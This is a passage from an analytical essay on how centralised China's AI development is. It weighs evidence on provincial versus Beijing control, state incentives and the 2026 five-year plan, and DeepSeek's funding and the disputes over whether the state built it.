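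Johnson relies partly on the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI for evidence of what China's top leaders think. Xi told Politburo members to seize the advantage in AI and called for "autonomous and controllable" hardware and software, which Johnson considers a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. The session is good evidence that the leadership wanted independence from foreign technology, but the official summary, quoted in one of Johnson's notes, also includes a call for an innovation system "led by enterprises". Xi set a goal and expected companies to do much of the work.

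The Chinese term that Johnson translates as AGI is also ambiguous. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, points out in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the term means "general-purpose" AI and need not imply human-like intelligence. Many of Johnson's examples are local. Anhui's provincial government, for instance, co-hosted a "general AI" competition and offered subsidies to some winning projects if they located there. This looks much like the local rivalry that Sheehan described in 2018, though under a new slogan. Sheehan found little about frontier AI in the August 2025 policy, but he accepted that a hidden AGI programme "can't be ruled out".

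### Provinces and companies

Singer and Sheehan seem to contradict Bartley. They argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. Leaders tighten control over companies when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when China seems to be falling behind. On this view, the crackdown ended in late 2022 and a looser period lasted until early 2025, the same years in which Bartley sees control moving upward.

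Both accounts can be right, because a government can give companies more freedom and still take decisions away from provinces. Singer and Sheehan mostly describe how regulators treat companies, while Bartley focuses on Beijing's control over local governments and strategic supply chains.

The theory of cycles rests on only one tightening and one loosening in eight years. The crackdown coincided with Xi's campaign against inequality and with the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much technological confidence mattered. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that their pattern gives no clear forecast for 2025, when Chinese AI was strong and the economy weak.

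*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), examines the state's influence over companies as an investor, a regulator and a buyer. It finds that the state owned an average of 6.17 per cent of the 15 "national champions" that the science ministry named between 2017 and 2019. The paper's table shows state equity in only five of the 15, although its text gives the number as three. The surveillance company Hikvision, at 41.6 per cent, accounts for almost half of the total.

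Ownership figures may also understate the state's influence. They generally cover parent companies, but the state has bought "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. These stakes are often only about 1 per cent and can carry a veto over investments or senior appointments. Cheng and Lim argue that companies adjust to official priorities without orders, because their executives know what officials expect. This is plausible but difficult to test, since a company that anticipates what officials want may behave like one following the market.

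According to Cheng and Lim, local governments regulate more through subsidies than through commands. When officials buy from companies, they restrict what those companies can do with government data, which weakens the common claim that China's AI firms have free use of it. But the sample of 15 companies is becoming dated and includes none of the newer language-model start-ups, such as DeepSeek.

In *Techno-Federalism*, Jason Jia-Xi Wu treats the technology industry as a third force beside central and local government. He accepts that authority is more centralised in China than in the United States, but argues that Chinese local governments have a pivotal role in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. He adds that companies in both countries exploit differences between jurisdictions and act as co-regulators. The softening of China's generative AI rules in 2023 fits this description.

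### Xi's complaint about the provinces

In July 2025, at a conference on urban policy in Beijing, Xi criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries, including AI. Bartley, citing a report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, says Xi complained of duplication and waste. Xi also denounced officials who chased ambitious projects to win promotion and avoided responsibility when the projects failed.

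Bartley presents the speech as part of a clampdown on local autonomy, and it does show Xi trying to impose order. But it equally supports the fragmentation reading. Eight years after the 2017 plan, local governments were still copying one another's investments, which would be unlikely if a single plan had divided the work among them. Xi's remark about promotion also supports Sheehan's account of why local officials took up AI, which was largely an inference in 2018.

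Computing centres may provide the best test of whether local governments did what the speech called for. MERICS reported in 2025 that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing resources were unused, and blamed excitement about language models among companies and local governments. The national five-year plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure". Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, told DigiChina that this reasserts central authority over where new capacity goes. If local governments now build data centres only with Beijing's approval, that would be much stronger evidence of central control than the speech.

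### AI Plus and the 2026 five-year plan

A month after Xi's speech, the State Council gave local governments a new reason to invest. On 26 August 2025 it published detailed guidance for AI Plus, a national initiative to spread AI through industry, science, public services and other parts of the economy. The guidance called for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* points out that there is no objective way to measure these targets, but officials in the provinces would still study the text for hints about what Beijing wanted. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* also treats the targets as signals and looks to provincial and sectoral documents for the details.

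Sheehan calls this "call-and-response" policy, a new name for the process he had described in 2018, and adds that it relies on private investors following the officials' lead. The National Development and Reform Commission wrote the AI Plus guidance and coordinates the initiative, but provinces have considerable freedom to choose their own projects. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, had already responded by promising a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027.

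Sheehan doubted that the method would work as well as it had after 2017. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, partly, he thought, because the crackdown had damaged investors' trust. Government revenue had also shrunk, from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025, and many local governments were short of cash. Singer (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*. Sheehan acknowledged that richer places such as Shanghai and Guangdong could still afford to experiment. These concerns assume that local governments and private investors, rather than Beijing, have to pay for AI Plus.

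Martin Chorzempa, an economist in Washington, counted 52 mentions of AI in China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The new plan also encourages exploring paths towards general-purpose AI. This supports Johnson's claim that general-purpose AI has become an official goal, although the government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention it.

Companies gained some formal freedom under the plan. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at the Georgetown centre, noted that leading companies working on state-funded projects are to have "greater autonomy" over technical methods, partners and spending. They are also to have a larger role in national decisions about technology. Murphy warned that the plan has few specifics, so these promises may have little effect.

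Beijing was meanwhile using incentives to influence companies' choices. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, described a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage in public procurement. Energy subsidies had reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that used Chinese chips. Sun argued that the state was making its preferred choices the cheapest rather than telling firms which models to build or which chips to adopt. Zhipu AI, a language-model company, had adapted its models to Huawei's chips before officials finished the plan.

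Companies still make the decisions and can turn down the incentives, so this is not central planning in the full sense. The difference is smaller for companies that depend on government customers. Sun said compatibility with Chinese hardware was already "a de facto requirement" for large public contracts.

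## DeepSeek and the dispute over who deserves the credit

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons through a problem before answering, and let anyone download it. A week later the company's app topped the iPhone charts in six countries, including the United States, and shares in American chip makers fell, as the Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?* recounts. Western analysts had spent two years arguing about whether Beijing was taking back control. DeepSeek's success surprised many of them, and they variously credited its owner, China's public institutions and the Communist Party.

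### State support before and after R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. He had made his money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade shares. According to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026), High-Flyer funded DeepSeek entirely from its own balance sheet, and the company took no outside venture capital until 2026. The group had also secured 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, as Scanlon notes in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), an article for the website Lawfare.

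DeepSeek received little documented state support in this period. By December 2023, authorities in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, had designated it a "national high-tech enterprise", which brings lower taxes and access to subsidies and research grants. Scanlon calls the status coveted, but hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have it. She does not say how much DeepSeek received.

She also cites a meeting at which Liang offered Premier Li Qiang his opinions. Chinese state media reported it on 20 January 2025, the day R1 was released, but she dates it to early 2024, which would make it a clear sign of official favour a year before the release. Officials had evidently noticed DeepSeek by January 2025, but an invitation on release day came too late to help the company build the model.

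The state did much more after DeepSeek's release. Three days later, the Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) over five years to the AI supply chain. In February, Li urged state-owned companies to spend more on AI. Guangdong's Party chief mentioned industrial policy and related terms 79 times in one speech, praised DeepSeek and told the province's cities to catch up. Scanlon includes the bank's pledge in her account of how China produced DeepSeek, although it came too late to have contributed.

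### A private success

The simplest reading is that a privately funded company beat the science ministry's "national champions". In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen traced the company's strengths to the trading firm High-Flyer. Trading firms often run their own data centres and look for unorthodox ways to make them faster, and he saw that background in DeepSeek's efficient training methods. Liang said in a July 2024 interview that the problem was the bans on advanced chips and that "money has never been the problem".

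The 2017 plan also could not have given detailed guidance. Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation, and did not yet see the potential of generative models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

DeepSeek's training bill of about $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the model that preceded R1. It was calculated from 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. Many commentators misleadingly contrasted it with the hundreds of millions that American companies spend. Allen pointed out that the figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and all later fine-tuning. He cited an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers. This is far more than the $420 million that congressional investigators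 later gave as DeepSeek's initial funding from High-Flyer. Other backers might explain the difference, but so could High-Flyer's own trading computers or an error in the estimate.

DeepSeek's success counts against the view that China's AI development is fully centrally planned, because Beijing apparently neither paid for the company nor chose it. But DeepSeek is only one company, and Beijing could still direct much of the rest of the industry.

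### The official registry

China's internet regulator keeps a public registry that covers far more companies. Developers must file generative AI services there before offering them to the public. Two researchers have turned the filings into datasets, first for Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* (April 2025) and then for Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, which studies records up to November 2025. The regulator's own totals appear in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

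| Source | Records up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivium China | April 2025 | Generative tools of all kinds | 3,739 |
| Qian | November 2025 | Generative tools of all kinds | Over 6,000 |
| MLex | End of 2025 | Generative AI services with a national filing | 748 |

In April 2025, 3,234 of the 3,739 records belonged to "deep synthesis", an older category that includes simple tools such as product-picture generators. The larger totals therefore do not mean that China has thousands of rivals to DeepSeek.

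Qian found that private companies had dominated both the development and deployment of models since 2023. State bodies were becoming more active but mostly built specialised tools. Tongji University, for example, made a model for civil engineers, and state-controlled banks filed seven customer-service assistants. Trivium China attributed about 22 per cent of tools (834 of 3,739) to state-affiliated organisations, a broad category that includes companies in which a state fund holds only a small stake.

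Qian's other main finding is that leading developers are pursuing different paths. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on general-purpose text models, while Alibaba's filings lean towards online retail and Tencent's towards entertainment. This counts against the view that the whole industry is racing towards AGI on Beijing's instructions. But a filing for a shopping assistant counts as much as one for a frontier model, so registration totals (66 for Alibaba and three for DeepSeek in April 2025) do not show where a company spends most of its money or computing power.

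Qian acknowledges other gaps in the registry. It treats successive versions of a model as one entry, so V3 and R1 both appear as "DeepSeek". It leaves out military research and tools that companies use internally. Approval takes two to five months, which makes the dates less precise.

Above all, a registry records who offers a service, not who funds it or directs its development. A private company with a secret state contract would look the same as one without. Local governments also pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for certain foundation models. The number of filings therefore partly reflects subsidies, though these come from competing cities rather than a central plan. Qian calls the result a hybrid, a more cautious conclusion than the article's subtitle, "a free-for-all,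 not a central plan".

### Public foundations

Scanlon, a researcher at CNAS, gives the state much more credit. She describes DeepSeek as the product of a "state-backed innovation strategy" consisting of guidance funds, research grants, government contracts and vouchers for computing power. At least 17 provinces, including Zhejiang, had promised vouchers worth up to about $300,000 per company.

Her article documents the programmes but does not trace any of this money to DeepSeek. The closest link is that Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, was the second-largest beneficiary of a national research programme. That funding did not go to his company, although it may have helped train people he later hired. In one of her examples, the state pushed High-Flyer into AI by accident, when a 2021 crackdown on speculative investment forced the company to look for another business and it chose one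 that matched the government's priorities.

In March 2025, an article in The Diplomat credited Hangzhou rather than Beijing with DeepSeek's success. Local governments there offered start-ups cheap land and rent, tax breaks and help with recruitment, while strong universities supplied graduates and Alibaba supplied money and technology. The article contrasted the city with Shenzhen, which has an eighth of the land and no leading university, and gives most of its industrial land to giants such as the carmaker BYD. The comparison provides some support for the local explanation, because both cities spent heavily but only Hangzhou became known for start-ups like DeepSeek.

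Even so, the evidence about DeepSeek itself is mostly that its offices are in a district with tens of thousands of technology start-ups. The evidence is better for another Hangzhou company, the video-game studio Game Science, whose founder named local policy as a key reason for moving there in 2018. The article includes no similar statement from Liang.

The Atlantic Council took a middle position within days of the app's success. It judged that DeepSeek had not received "extensive, direct benefits from the government" but had gained from years of investment in universities and technology. This is probably the most defensible form of the argument that the state deserves some credit. DeepSeek hired mainly from top Chinese universities, and the state pays for much of China's science education. But its competitors could hire from the same universities, so public spending does not explain why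 DeepSeek succeeded before companies with more official support, though it may help explain why China could produce such a company.

If universities and city governments deserve the credit, DeepSeek's success also fits the view that China's AI development is fragmented. Many governments educate engineers and subsidise office space, and central planning requires more than that.

### An arm of the state

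OpenAI (2025) went much further on 13 March, in proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. It described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", but named no subsidy and no official who had given the company an order. It argued better that DeepSeek posed a risk, because Chinese law can require companies to hand over user data and the Party might compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. But these risks apply to every AI company in China, and they concern what officials could demand in future rather than who built R1.

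In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China presented the results of a bipartisan investigation into DeepSeek (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal".

The investigators' evidence is uneven. They found from Chinese company records that Liang controlled DeepSeek through a majority stake in the partnership that owned 99 per cent of it. They also reported code on the login page that connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, but conceded that the extent of any data transfer was unconfirmed. According to tests they cited, DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 per cent of cases. This is state control over what a chatbot tells its users, but the same censorship rules apply to other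 public chatbots in China.

The committee relied mainly on associations to connect DeepSeek's origins to the state. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor, has links to a state-backed laboratory, and has a founder whose former teacher worked on drone swarms. None of this shows that an official paid for a model or chose what DeepSeek would build. The press release nevertheless calls DeepSeek's owner "CCP-linked", a label that obscures what the ownership records had shown.

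The committee also considered it highly likely that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of American ones, and said DeepSeek appeared to have used Nvidia chips that the United States had restricted. If both charges are true, some of the credit for R1 belongs to American companies rather than to the Party. The evidence for the first charge included a statement from OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek.

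### Commercial motives

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, argues that American companies had business reasons to stress a Chinese threat. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. The day after R1 came out, the chief executive of Scale AI, which had a $249 million Pentagon deal, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War".

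OpenAI's submission fits the pattern. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in it and found that every policy proposal invoked the country. OpenAI wanted to keep training its models on copyrighted work and to get relief from state laws, at a time when state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills. Fortune (2025) noted the change from earlier years, when Altman had often asked for regulation.

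A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Transformer accepts that some of the people who warn about China are sincere. There are also commercial interests on both sides. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and has called export controls "misguided", while DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any use of banned chips, as Allen told Congress. OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled but offered no evidence, so the claim was unsupported regardless of what OpenAI stood to gain.

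### State investors and Chinese chips

State money did reach DeepSeek in 2026. The company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in its first outside funding round, which closed in June. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself and stayed in charge. According to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to AGI. The largest prospective outside backers, Tencent and the battery maker CATL, were private companies.

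A second round, worth nearly $16 billion, followed in October. Its investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. According to company records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom joined Tencent, CATL and many others in a partnership that holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 per cent of the partnership's money, which gives it roughly 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek.

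By Trivium China's broad definition, DeepSeek would now count as state-affiliated. But the investment came 21 months after R1, so it is not evidence that the state built the company. The stake is too small to give voting control, though it could still carry special rights, like the golden shares Cheng and Lim describe. DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms.

Officials had already tried to influence DeepSeek and similar companies without owning shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's after it released R1. The company tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but ran into persistent technical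 problems. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model.

The chip episode is unusually direct evidence on whether Beijing can redirect a successful private firm. If the report is right, DeepSeek changed its plans at officials' urging, then changed them back when the hardware failed. That supports the view that state influence grew after 2022, especially over chips. It is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek is an arm of the state, since officials were pressing the company to change its suppliers, not telling it which model to build.
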